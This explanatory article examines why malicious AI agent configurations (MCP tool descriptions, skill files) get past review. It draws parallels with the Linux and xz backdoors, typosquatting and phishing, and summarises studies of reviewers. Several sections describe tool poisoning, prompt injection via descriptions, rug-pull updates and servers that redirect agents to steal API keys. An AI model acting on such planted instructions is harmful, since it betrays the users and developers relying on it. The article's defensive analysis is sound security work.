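# Why malicious AI agent configurations that look normal pass review

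## What an AI agent's configuration is and how it is reviewed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. Unlike a chatbot, an agent with the right tool can send an email as well as draft it. The model gets information about the available tools from descriptions of what each tool does, folders of instructions for particular tasks, and rules files that a project keeps beside its code. This text, together with the files around it, is the agent's configuration.

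Much of an AI agent's configuration comes from strangers. A developer who wants an agent to query a database or file a bug report usually installs something another person wrote, often from a registry, which is a public catalogue of packages, tools or skills. Some of what strangers publish is malicious, and some of the malicious files look like competent, ordinary documentation and get past both human reviewers and the programs meant to catch them.

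### How the text reaches the model

Most agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer wraps a service, such as a calendar or a database, in a small program called an MCP server. When an agent connects, it sends the server a `tools/list` request. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server answers with a definition of each tool: a unique name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the inputs the tool accepts. The agent's software then places these definitions in the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output.

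*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one request through this process. A user asks for Apple's third-quarter income. The agent fetches the tool definitions, the model picks a tool named `get_financial_statement` and fills in the ticker symbol and the type of statement, and the agent runs the call. The model matched the question to the tool using the tool's description, not a rule written by a programmer.

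The position of the text also matters. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface builds a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) by combining the tool definitions with any system prompt the developer supplied. In the published template, the tool definitions come first. So a tool description written by a stranger ends up in the same block of text as the developer's own instructions.

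An agent skill is a folder with an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and often some scripts. Agent Skills' *Specification* describes three stages of loading. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model selects a skill as relevant to the task, the agent loads the whole of `SKILL.md`. It loads other files in the folder only when the task needs them, and it can run a bundled script without the model reading the script.

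When an agent connects, an MCP server can also send general instructions, which the agent's software may add to the system prompt. Microsoft (2025) uses this feature in its MCP server for the Azure cloud and compares the instructions to an onboarding manual for the model.

According to the protocol's formal schema, which docs.rs reproduces, a description can be thought of as a "hint" to the model. In practice, it influences the model a good deal. Hasan and colleagues argue that a tool description is both a specification of how the tool behaves and a prompt that shapes what the model does next. When they filled in the missing parts of real descriptions, task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, though agents also took many more steps and did worse in about a sixth of cases. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project ran a small test of whether models follow a server's instructions.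 Over 40 code-review sessions, models followed a preferred three-step workflow in 17 of 20 sessions when the instructions asked for it and in 12 of 20 when they did not. All of the gain came from GPT-5-Mini, which went from 2 in 10 to 8 in 10. Claude Sonnet 4 already followed the workflow unprompted. Both models are now more than a year old and the sample is tiny, so the figures mostly show that such text can redirect a model and that the effect varies a lot.

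An attacker can use the same channel. Prompt injection is an attack in which text from a third party makes a model do something its user did not ask for; OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens it to phishing. When the text is in a tool's description or other metadata, it is called tool poisoning. It works because, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers put it, language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

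### What honest documentation looks like

Honest developers who follow the official guidance also write configurations that give orders, so a reviewer can't reliably identify an attack by whether the text gives orders or information.

Anthropic asks for "extremely detailed descriptions" of at least three or four sentences per tool, covering what the tool does and when the model should and shouldn't use it. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to write as if to a new hire, and reports that small refinements in wording can produce large improvements. GitHub (2025) gives "always use tool A before tool B" as a typical example of its official server's instructions. The MCP project's examples include calling an authentication tool before any tool that fetches data, and validating a database's schema and backing up the database before migrating it.

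Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends numbered steps and descriptions with explicit triggers ("Use when working with PDF files"). For fragile operations, it recommends leaving the model no discretion. Its sample skill for a database migration contains an instruction to run exactly one script without changing the command. A sample report template begins with "ALWAYS". The documentation host Mintlify quotes Anthropic's guide to creating skills as recommending slightly "pushy" descriptions, because Claude tends not to use skills when they would help.

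The MCP project warns developers against marketing claims and general behavioural instructions unrelated to the server (its example is an order to talk like a pirate). A reviewer can therefore recognise an instruction unrelated to the tool's job as out of place, but one related to the job would look normal.

Sloppy descriptions are also a poor warning sign. Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions; 56% didn't clearly state the tool's purpose. A reviewer who rejected vague descriptions would reject most honest tools and still approve a malicious tool with a clear description.

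### One harmless sentence

Take a database server with two tools. `get_schema` returns the names of the tables and columns, and `run_query` runs a query. The description of `run_query` reads:

> Runs a read-only query on the database. Always call get_schema first, so that the query uses the correct table and column names.

This is good documentation because the second sentence keeps the model from guessing at column names and writing queries that fail. But that sentence might also worry a cautious reviewer, because it gives an order, uses the word "always", and requires the model to call a second tool that the user never mentioned.

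A dishonest person could publish the server with exactly the same sentence. Whether the sentence does any harm depends on what `get_schema` does when the agent calls it, and the sentence contains no information about that. Honest and dishonest authors have the same reason to write it, so even a careful reading gives a reviewer no evidence about whether the server is malicious.

Evidence from outside the sentence would help, namely the code that runs when the agent calls the tool and the tool's provenance (who made it, how it arrived and whether anyone has changed it since). Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, faced a similar problem when trying to find unapproved AI agents on company laptops. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that has no AI in it, and that no rule about the structure of processes and connections can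 separate the two. In their tests, two such rules flagged every harmless twin, while a detector that also checked the identity of the remote service flagged none. The tests covered only 24 programs on one workstation, and the task was different, but when two tools look the same, it is likewise useful to check who is behind them.

### Imitation and concealment

The database example is a case of imitation, in which harmful content is in plain view but reads like normal content of its kind. In concealment, the reviewer never sees the harmful content, because the screen leaves it out, it sits in a script that nobody opened, or it arrived after the review.

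The MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. Servers that support change notifications should notify subscribed clients when the list changes, but a person who approved a tool's description has no guarantee that the model will receive the same description later.

Concealment and imitation call for different remedies. Better display and record-keeping help against concealment. The MCP project, for instance, recommends that client software let users see what servers add to the model's context, and a program that compares today's files with the approved ones will find any change. These measures don't help against imitation, because the reviewer has already seen all of the text and it looked fine. Real attacks often combine the two, with a plausible description in front of a script that contains harmful code, so it helps to ask which one misled the reviewer in any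 particular failure.

### How much there is to review

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 public tools on 19,388 MCP servers by February 2026, up from about 4,888 tools thirteen months earlier.

The mix of tools that agents use has also changed. Stein separates tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although they make up only 36% of the tools available. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein measures use by downloads, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers. Downloads are a rough proxy because they don't show whether a tool was called, and each download of a server counts towards every tool on it. The direction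 of the trend is probably right, but the exact percentages are less certain. The shift matters for review because a deceived agent can do more damage if it can make payments as well as read data.

Skills are even more numerous. SkillsMP, a registry that indexes public skill files from GitHub, listed 1,640,440 of them on June 6, 2026, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026). *@skills* (2026) reports a narrower crawl in July that found 56,804 skill folders in 1,133 repositories. These included official collections from Amazon's cloud division, Google and Stripe, as well as the work of individuals and of aggregators who re-host other people's skills.

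All this has also become easier to write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. Fluent, well-organised documentation is therefore even weaker evidence of effort than it used to be.

### The three reviewers

A person can review a configuration before installing it and again when the agent is about to call a tool. Under the safety principles in the Model Context Protocol specification, users should understand what each tool does before authorising it, and applications must get consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce either principle. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications and found that only 37.2% wait for approval before a tool runs. Logs are kept by 90.8%, but a log helps only after the tool has run. In most of these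 applications, then, the only human review is the one done before installation.

The text to review can be long. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that the average software-engineering skill is 2,078 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words of English, and the longest is 37,499 tokens. A person who reads it all can judge whether the steps make sense for the stated purpose, and can look up the publisher. But they don't see what a remote server does with the data it receives, text that the interface leaves out, or later versions.

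**A scanner** is a program that inspects a configuration and reports whether it looks dangerous, typically by matching it against rules for known phrases, risky commands and invisible characters. It reads every file in full, including text that isn't displayed on screen, so it works well against many kinds of concealment. It is also fast enough to cover whole marketplaces. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) scanned 6,309 skill listings from 2,392 publishers in about four weeks, with no missing reports. But a rule can't detect the purpose of a sentence. A pattern that matches "Always call get_schema first" will also match thousands of honest descriptions.

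**An AI judge** is a language model used to decide whether a configuration is malicious. Unlike rules, it can compare the instructions with the stated purpose and flag that a weather tool has no reason to handle passwords. Majeed and colleagues used a language model for a similar reason. They wanted to sort code repositories by type, found that no keyword or dependency cleanly separated the types, and concluded that the job required reading how each project used MCP. But an AI judge that gets only the text is in the same position as the human reader in our database example. It is also vulnerable in another way, because the text was written by a stranger and may contain instructions that the model might follow.

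### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate measure how well each of these reviewers performs. Recall is the share of malicious items that the reviewer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

Majeed and colleagues built a classifier to detect MCP applications rather than malice, but error rates are calculated the same way for both. They labelled 68 repositories by hand, 21 of which were MCP applications. The classifier found 19 of the 21, a recall of 0.905, and misclassified none of the other 47, a false-positive rate of zero. When they ran it on nearly 7,000 repositories and checked 30 of its 1,727 hits, one was wrong. The zero measured on 47 repositories therefore indicates a low false-positive rate, but doesn't show that false positives never occur.

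How far to trust an alarm depends on the scanner's recall, its false-positive rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all reviewed items that are malicious. Suppose a scanner with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% reviews 1,000 skills.

| | Test set, half malicious | Registry, 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 500 | 10 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 450 | 9 |
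| Harmless skills flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 90% | about 8% |

The scanner is the same in both columns. Nine in ten of its alarms are real on the test set, but eleven in twelve are false in the registry, so reviewers will soon learn to dismiss them without checking. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% helps a great deal, since the registry column then has about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones. But SkillsMP holds more than 1.6 million skills, and if nearly all of them are harmless, a 1% rate still produces about 16,000 false alarms.

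## Two disguised backdoors in open-source software: Linux in 2003 and xz Utils in 2024

Programmers dealt with harmful text that looks normal long before AI agents existed. Anyone can read open-source code, and maintainers often have to judge changes from people they have never met. Attackers tried to exploit this arrangement in the Linux kernel in November 2003 and in xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools, in early 2024. In each case they planted a backdoor, a hidden way to get access that a computer's normal controls would refuse.

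### Two lines in the Linux kernel

In 2003 the Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel, the core of the operating system, in a system called BitKeeper. Some people disliked BitKeeper, so the project also offered a copy of the code in another system, CVS. Every change to the master copy came with a short explanation and a pointer to the record of its approval, according to computer scientist Ed Felten's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (Freedom to Tinker, 2013).

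Someone broke into the CVS server and added two lines to `wait4`, a function that programs use to wait for something to happen. The lines looked like a routine check that returns an error when a program calls the function with a forbidden combination of options. A reader would expect the check to test whether the user's ID number was zero, which in the C language is written with `==`. The code used `=`, which assigns a value, so it set the ID to zero. User zero on Linux is "root", the account with unlimited rights, so any program that called `wait4` with those options would have gained control of the machine.

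Felten thought that an expert reading casually would see harmless error checking, and that only a very careful one would notice the missing character. Even a reviewer who noticed could have taken it for an accident, because typing one equals sign instead of two is a common mistake. But as InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) points out, `wait4` has no reason to deal with the user's ID at all. A reviewer who asked what the function was for would have had a better chance of catching the backdoor than one who proofread the line.

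An automatic check exposed the two lines, although anyone could have read them in the public CVS copy. Larry McVoy, whose company BitMover ran the export from BitKeeper to CVS, explained the check on the kernel mailing list the same day (McVoy (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*). Every night a program compared checksums of the public copy and BitMover's own copy, and emailed the staff if they differed. (A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, which changes if the contents change.) McVoy saw the mismatch in the morning, ran tests to rule out a bug in the export program, and repaired the public copy that afternoon. The change also lacked the link to a BitKeeper record that every genuine change carried.

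The comparison worked without anyone having to understand the code. A mismatch was also worth taking seriously, because developers had almost no legitimate reason to edit the clone directly. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack* gives this as the reason the attack was discovered so quickly.

It's less clear how close the attack came to succeeding. McVoy thought a developer working from the CVS copy might have unknowingly sent in a patch (a proposed change) containing the two lines. Linus Torvalds (2003) ruled this out in the same thread. Changes reached a release either through BitKeeper, from people who wouldn't have used the CVS copy, or as patches emailed to him, and he said that patches to core files would be read through and need an explanation. His answer therefore depends partly on a person noticing the lines, which was never tested because the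 checksum comparison exposed them first.

### A trusted contributor to xz Utils

The attacker who targeted Linux in 2003 had to break in to change the code, but the one who targeted xz Utils twenty years later had the maintainer's permission.

Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), yet one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it since 2009. In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch, and more followed. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next from the project's public records. From April 2022 several people complained on the mailing list that patches were moving too slowly and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that this was an unpaid hobby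 project, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Most of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks these people were probably fake. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code), 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 events on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. They found that most of Jia Tan's work was on documentation and translations. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well, fixed warnings, answered users' questions and announced releases. Only eight commits were malicious, all of them in 2024, more than two years after the first patch. Przymus and Durieux concede that keen, honest volunteers often put in long hours and gain expertise quickly,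 as Jia Tan did, though this might seem suspicious in hindsight. A maintainer who suspected all of them would soon have no help.

The harmful files were also hard to tell from normal ones. Jia Tan put most of the backdoor in binary files that were supposedly there to test the software. A compression library needs odd and damaged files for testing. According to a note in the project, written long before Jia Tan arrived, developers had made many of these files by hand and no more readable version existed, so reviewers had a reason not to expect one. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributions download and build. Collin confirmed on his page about the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), that the script was never in the project's public repository. Build tools routinely add files to release archives, so an extra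 script there was not unusual.

All of this was public, but the test files were unreadable by eye, and a reviewer who checked only the repository would never have seen the script. So the attack relied largely on concealment, and used imitation to keep people from looking further.

One malicious change was in plain view, though. In late February 2024 Jia Tan edited the test that determines whether a computer supports Landlock, a Linux security feature. The edit contained a small typing error that made the test always fail, which left the feature switched off. The commit lists Collin as the person who accepted it. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, though someone could have forged the record. Forgery is less likely because Collin found no signs of it in his later commit-by-commit review, which Tukaani also hosts. If Collin did miss the error, the person who knew the code best read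 a disguised line and let it through, much as Felten thought an expert might have done in 2003.

Jia Tan wrote good explanations, too. When the backdoor began to cause errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, they published a supposed fix as a distraction. The real fix was a new version of the infected test files. In the accompanying message, they wrote that the old files contained random data from one machine, and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them. Programmers are supposed to care about reproducibility, so this looked like conscientious work. It's probably the closest parallel in the xz case to a malicious skill with competent documentation.

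### Half a second too slow

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor after noticing that logins through ssh, the standard way to log in to a remote machine, were using a surprising amount of processing power. He had also seen Valgrind errors, but he wasn't reviewing xz at the time. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the infected version and 0.299 seconds without it. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to the xz project. He published his findings on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release.

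When the xz Utils backdoor was discovered, the infected versions were mostly in test editions of Linux distributions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor, and they attribute its discovery partly to luck.

A provenance check would have stopped the 2003 attack even if nobody had understood the code, but it would probably have passed the xz releases. Jia Tan was a real maintainer and signed the infected archives with a genuine signature. Comparing the archives with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but among many harmless differences, so the warning would have been far weaker than the one McVoy had. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a US government meeting on software supply chains stressed the importance of identifying who had developed a piece of software. The xz developers had a name, an email address and two years of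 useful work from Jia Tan, but they still didn't know who Jia Tan was.

### How often reviewers find planted flaws

Two incidents can't show how reliable human review is. Experiments can, because the researchers know where the flaws are.

In a 2013 study, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application that had seven known security flaws of three well-known types. None found all seven. A Berkeley dissertation that covers the study, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, reports that the reviewers' overall effectiveness was low and that neither experience nor education explained the large differences between them. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report flaws.

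Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran a larger experiment that separates two reasons for missing a flaw. They asked 146 participants, mostly working developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without telling them that the study was about security. They randomly gave each participant code with one of two flaws, both caused by a failure to check what the user typed in. One was SQL injection, a widely taught flaw in which a program pastes the user's text straight into a database command. In the other, less familiar flaw, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

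| | Textbook flaw | Less familiar flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it unprompted | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after a warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

The warning told participants that the code had a vulnerability, but not what kind. It helped nearly half of those who had missed the textbook flaw, several of whom said they hadn't been thinking about security. It helped only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw. Some of them found an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted to check effort, and took it for the vulnerability. So a reminder to look for security problems helps mainly when people would recognise the problem.

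That's discouraging for reviewers of agent configurations, few of whom have many familiar attacks in mind. The flaws in the experiment also looked like honest mistakes, and nobody had tried to disguise them. A real attacker would presumably choose something closer to the unfamiliar kind. On the other hand, the participants were volunteers reading strangers' code, with nothing at stake. A maintainer who has worked on a program for years might do better, although the Landlock error suggests that this isn't always true.

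Reviewers outside the laboratory also often seem to pay little attention to security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 about how they review code, and most didn't immediately mention security as a focus.

Review is still useful. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the programming language PHP. Reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of security weakness. They notice a wide range of problems, though this finding doesn't show what share of flaws they catch. Braz and colleagues also cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. But review can prevent many accidental flaws and still be a poor defence against one person who keeps trying until a malicious change is accepted.

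### Why malware detection turned to behaviour

Antivirus programs have faced a similar problem for decades. Early ones relied mainly on signatures, which are byte sequences taken from known malware. Matching signatures is fast and causes few false alarms, but it only works on malware that somebody has already caught. Malware authors responded by encrypting or compressing each copy differently, so that the bytes changed while the program did the same thing. Scanners couldn't flag every encrypted or compressed program, because honest companies also pack their software this way. Other attackers hid harmful code inside working copies of legitimate programs, published packages under names that resemble popular ones, or used administration tools already on the victim's machine.

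A malicious file that closely resembles a legitimate one contains little to tell them apart. So security companies added detection based on behaviour. They run a program in isolation, or watch it on the user's computer, and look for actions such as reading saved passwords. An attacker can easily change a file's bytes, but a program that steals passwords has to read them at some point. The same reasoning applies to auditing an agent's skills while they run.

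The xz backdoor shows the weakness of detecting malware by signature. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* cites an analysis by the security company Kaspersky that found the backdoor hard to detect with traditional malware scanning because it was built into the process that assembles the software. Antivirus programs began to flag the test files after Freund's report, and Collin considered removing the files from the project's history partly for that reason. By then the files were publicly known, and they were harmless without the missing script.

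Monitoring what a program does can also miss malware. A backup program reads every file on a computer, and so does a program that steals them. Malware can also stay inactive while it is being observed. Freund found that the xz backdoor did this under some debugging tools, and it was designed to respond only to its owner's hidden commands, so a test that waited for malicious behaviour would probably have missed it. Freund instead noticed the extra work the infected code did at every login, which its author had failed to hide.

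### Code has a fixed meaning, and instructions to a model don't

This history applies only partly to agent configurations. The rules of C determine what the altered line in `wait4` does, and its effect is the same for every reader. A person who knows those rules, or a program that applies them, can work out the effect without running the code. No program can work out what every possible program will do, and practical analysis tools both miss flaws and report false ones. But the code has a definite meaning, which people can often recover with enough work. That's why Collin could go back through years of Jia Tan's commits and decide, one at a time, which were malicious.

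No equivalent rules determine how a language model will respond to a sentence. The effect of "Always call get_schema first" depends on which model reads it, what other tools are available, what the user has asked for and what `get_schema` returns. In the small MCP test described earlier, the same text changed one model's behaviour a great deal and the other's not at all. A reviewer who tests a description on one model learns only how that model responded that time, and the model's next version may respond differently. Attackers face the same uncertainty, because the author of a malicious tool description can't be sure the model will follow it, whereas whoever edited `wait4` knew exactly what the line would do.

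The checks that don't depend on what the text means carry over best to agent configurations. A program like McVoy's works as well on English as on C, and ordinary code analysis still works on the scripts in a skill's folder. Neither helps much against instructions that were harmful from the first version.

### What open review contributed

Supporters of open source can fairly reply that openness helped catch both backdoors. In a comment on the Linux news site LWN, dlang (2003, *One attempt thwarted*) argued that BitKeeper's engineers were among the many eyes on the code and just happened to be the first to notice the change. There is some truth in this. According to the computer scientist Douglas Jones, writing that month (*Thwarted Linux backdoor*), McVoy was at first merely annoyed that someone hadn't logged a change properly. Then another member of the mailing list asked what the change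 was for. People recognised the backdoor only in the discussion that followed, according to a reader's comment under CITP Blog's *Linux Backdoor Attempt Thwarted*.

Freund depended on openness even more. He didn't work on xz and says he isn't a security researcher, but he could download the release archive, compare it with the repository and see what someone had added. With closed software, he might only have been able to report that logins were slow. After he shared his findings, Florian Weimer isolated the injected code and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to detect vulnerable machines. Freund later thanked the many others who had helped.

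In both cases, someone first noticed an anomaly. Once people knew where to look, they could quickly find out what it meant because the code was open. Users of many agent tools can't inspect the code this way. If a developer notices that a remote MCP server has become oddly slow, they can time its replies and reread its tool descriptions, but they can't read the code that would explain the delay because it is on the publisher's machine.

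## Look-alike tools and what people choose from names and descriptions

A developer who needs a tool usually finds it in a list that shows its name, a short description and perhaps a download count. Few people read the code before installing, so they rely heavily on the name. If a colleague recommends a Python library called `requests` and the developer finds `requests` in the registry, they reasonably conclude from the name that it's the same library by the same people.

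A familiar name is weak evidence that a package is genuine, because in many registries anyone can register any name that is still free. Typosquatting means registering a name that looks like a popular one, in the hope that developers will mistype the popular name or copy the wrong one. If someone asks a package manager (the program that fetches and installs packages) for `reqeusts`, they get the package with that name, if one exists. The wrong name may come from a typo, an error in a tutorial or, as *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) points out, a language model that made it up.

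### Tschacher's misspelled packages

In 2015 and 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, tested how often people install look-alike packages. He uploaded his own to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the main public registries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* reports that he used 214 names and that an algorithm generated 166 of them.

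Each package contained a small program that ran during installation. *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) reports that the program recorded basic facts about the computer and sent them to Tschacher's server. It also printed a message telling the user that they had probably installed the wrong package. Tschacher was therefore counting computers that had run his code, which is better evidence than a count of downloads.

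He received 45,334 requests from 17,289 internet addresses over two phases totaling about two months, according to his own account, quoted in *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016). PyPI packages accounted for 15,221 of the addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. About 43% of the installers had administrator rights, so a malicious package could have taken over their whole machines.

Each address doesn't necessarily represent one person. About a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace to a host name belonged to Amazon's cloud, where automated scripts probably do much of the installing. Even so, nearly 300 new addresses a day is a lot for packages that people installed by mistake.

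The program also searched the computer's command history for other wrong names that people had tried, until the registries' operators asked for changes to the experiment. Many of these weren't misspellings. For example, people had tried to install `urllib2`, which already came with Python, or had shortened `scikit-learn` to `scikit`. Tschacher registered some of these names for his second phase, and they worked well.

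### What a registry can check

*Further analysis of PyPI typosquatting* (Edge, 2020) reports that PyPI closed one of these gaps in 2017, when it began to block new packages that share a name with part of Python's standard library. Misspellings are harder to block because legitimate names also resemble one another. In the comments under Edge's 2016 article, a reader suggested rejecting any name that sounds like an existing one, using Soundex, which gives similar-sounding English words the same code. Another reader replied that PyPI's 85,000 packages had only 6,734 Soundex codes, or about 13 packages per code, so the rule would have held up many honest developers. PyPI had grown to 619,000 packages by January 2025, according to *TypoSmart* (2025).

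A more precise check counts the single-character changes that turn one name into another. Edge describes a study in which John Speed Meyers and Bentz Tozer classified the names used in 40 real attacks on PyPI users between 2017 and 2020. Eighteen were misspellings, such as `djanga` for `django`, and all of them were within two changes of the real name. But 24 relied on confusion, such as `nmap-python` for `python-nmap` (two names did both), and 17 of those were at least three changes away. A registry that checked every new name within two changes of a popular one would have caught all the misspellings but missed those 17, which are also names that a careful typist could choose on purpose.

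Defenders can also register look-alike names before attackers do. In July 2018 William Bengtson registered about 1,100 names that differed from popular PyPI packages only by a missing hyphen or underscore. His packages were harmless and produced an error that pointed to the right name. They received 530,950 install commands in a little over two years.

### Choosing among 13 servers

A person choosing an MCP server usually sees its description and so has a chance to notice that something is wrong, unlike someone who gets the wrong package by mistyping a command. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice malicious servers. They built an imitation of the websites that list MCP servers and put 13 servers on it, four of them malicious. Each had a detailed description, source code and set-up instructions.

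Each of the four servers used a different method. One, a weather service, secretly took the user's API keys, which are passwords that programs use for online services. A second server's descriptions changed how the agent used tools from other, trusted servers. A third was meant to work normally at first and turn malicious in a later update, which security researchers call a rug pull. The last had clean code and descriptions but sent the agent to an outside resource containing malicious instructions. Song and colleagues made all four look legitimate but left subtle signs that a careful reader could find.

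The 20 participants came through university mailing lists and research institutes, and then through other participants' recommendations. Most were developers, researchers or students. Six had a security role, and 18 already knew something about MCP. Everyone heard a short briefing on agents and MCP before starting.

In the first task, participants chose servers for a trip-planning agent without being told that some were malicious. They picked 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 participants (75%) picked at least one malicious server. Drawing three of the 13 servers at random would include a malicious one about 71% of the time. The participants weren't choosing at random, since a weather service suits a travel planner, but nothing they read seems to have steered them away from the malicious servers. One participant explained that they paid more attention to what the servers did.

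Song and colleagues then told the participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to say which.

| Malicious servers found | Participants |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| All 4 | 1 |

Together, the participants found 23 of a possible 80 malicious servers, a recall of 29%. They averaged 1.15 each, while someone who named four servers at random would average 1.23, though some participants may have named fewer than four. Song and colleagues don't report how many harmless servers participants flagged as malicious, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The six participants with a security role did better, finding 2.2 malicious servers on average compared with 0.7 for the other 14, although one of the six found none.

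Most participants looked in the wrong place for at least some of the attacks. Fourteen relied mainly on the source code, which they checked for file access, outside connections and obfuscated passages. These checks make sense for ordinary malware, but some of these servers did their harm through descriptions. Even participants with security or development experience knew little about how a description can redirect an agent. Three people used language models to analyse the code, and the models flagged suspicious functions in two types of attack. However, one of the three reported that the models misclassified instructions that manipulated other servers' tools as legitimate tool descriptions.

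In the last task, participants learned which four servers were malicious and had to explain how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four. Of the 12 people who had found at least one malicious server earlier, five correctly explained the weather service's method and only one explained the rug pull. A rug pull is the hardest attack to work out from a listing because the harmful version arrives after the user has chosen the server.

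In interviews afterwards, at least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified badges and a platform's security assurances increase their trust and make them less watchful. Song and colleagues had already tested how reliable such assurances are by submitting a server to three real listing sites, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, with documentation that openly said it simulated malicious behaviour. All three sites accepted it, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The server did nothing harmful, so a scanner that looked only for harmful behaviour would have been right to pass it, but a reviewer who had read the documentation would surely have questioned it.

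With a sample of only 20 people, if 75% chose a malicious server, the true figure for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. People who recruit one another also tend to be alike. The participants knew that the platform was a simulation, so they had nothing to lose. Almost a third of its servers were malicious, which is probably far more than in a real registry. Song and colleagues expect ordinary users to do worse because they depend more on descriptions. That may be true, but someone connecting a tool to their company's email might also take more care than a volunteer in an experiment.

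The study also can't show how much a warning helps. Participants chose servers before the warning and judged which ones were malicious after it. These are different tasks, and no group did the second without a warning. The code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues tested the same task before and after a warning, and the warning helped mainly with flaws people could recognise. Few participants in the MCP study knew what a malicious description looks like.

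### What phishing research found

Phishing, in which a fake email or website imitates one the victim trusts, is a similar problem that researchers have studied for much longer. For *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Rachna Dhamija, J. D. Tygar and Marti Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fraudulent. The most successful fake, a copy of a bank's website at an address with two v's in place of a w, fooled about 90% of the participants. Nearly a quarter of the participants judged sites only by their content and appearance, which a forger can copy, and never looked at the address bar or the browser's other security indicators. Someone who picks an MCP server based on its description makes much the same mistake.

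Phishing warnings can work well when they interrupt the user. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong found that 79% of the participants who saw a warning that interrupted them heeded it, while only one person heeded a passive warning that didn't block the page. But the fake sites in that experiment had already been identified to the browser. No one has yet identified a good imitation of an honest tool as malicious, so a general warning that some tools are malicious leaves the user with the difficult task of working out which ones.

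People also get used to warnings. Nine participants in the MCP study said they stopped looking closely at permission requests and similar dialogs after the first few uses. One of the nine, the only participant who had found all four malicious servers, said they now approve everything by default. An agent can call dozens of tools within minutes, so reading every request would leave little time for anything else.

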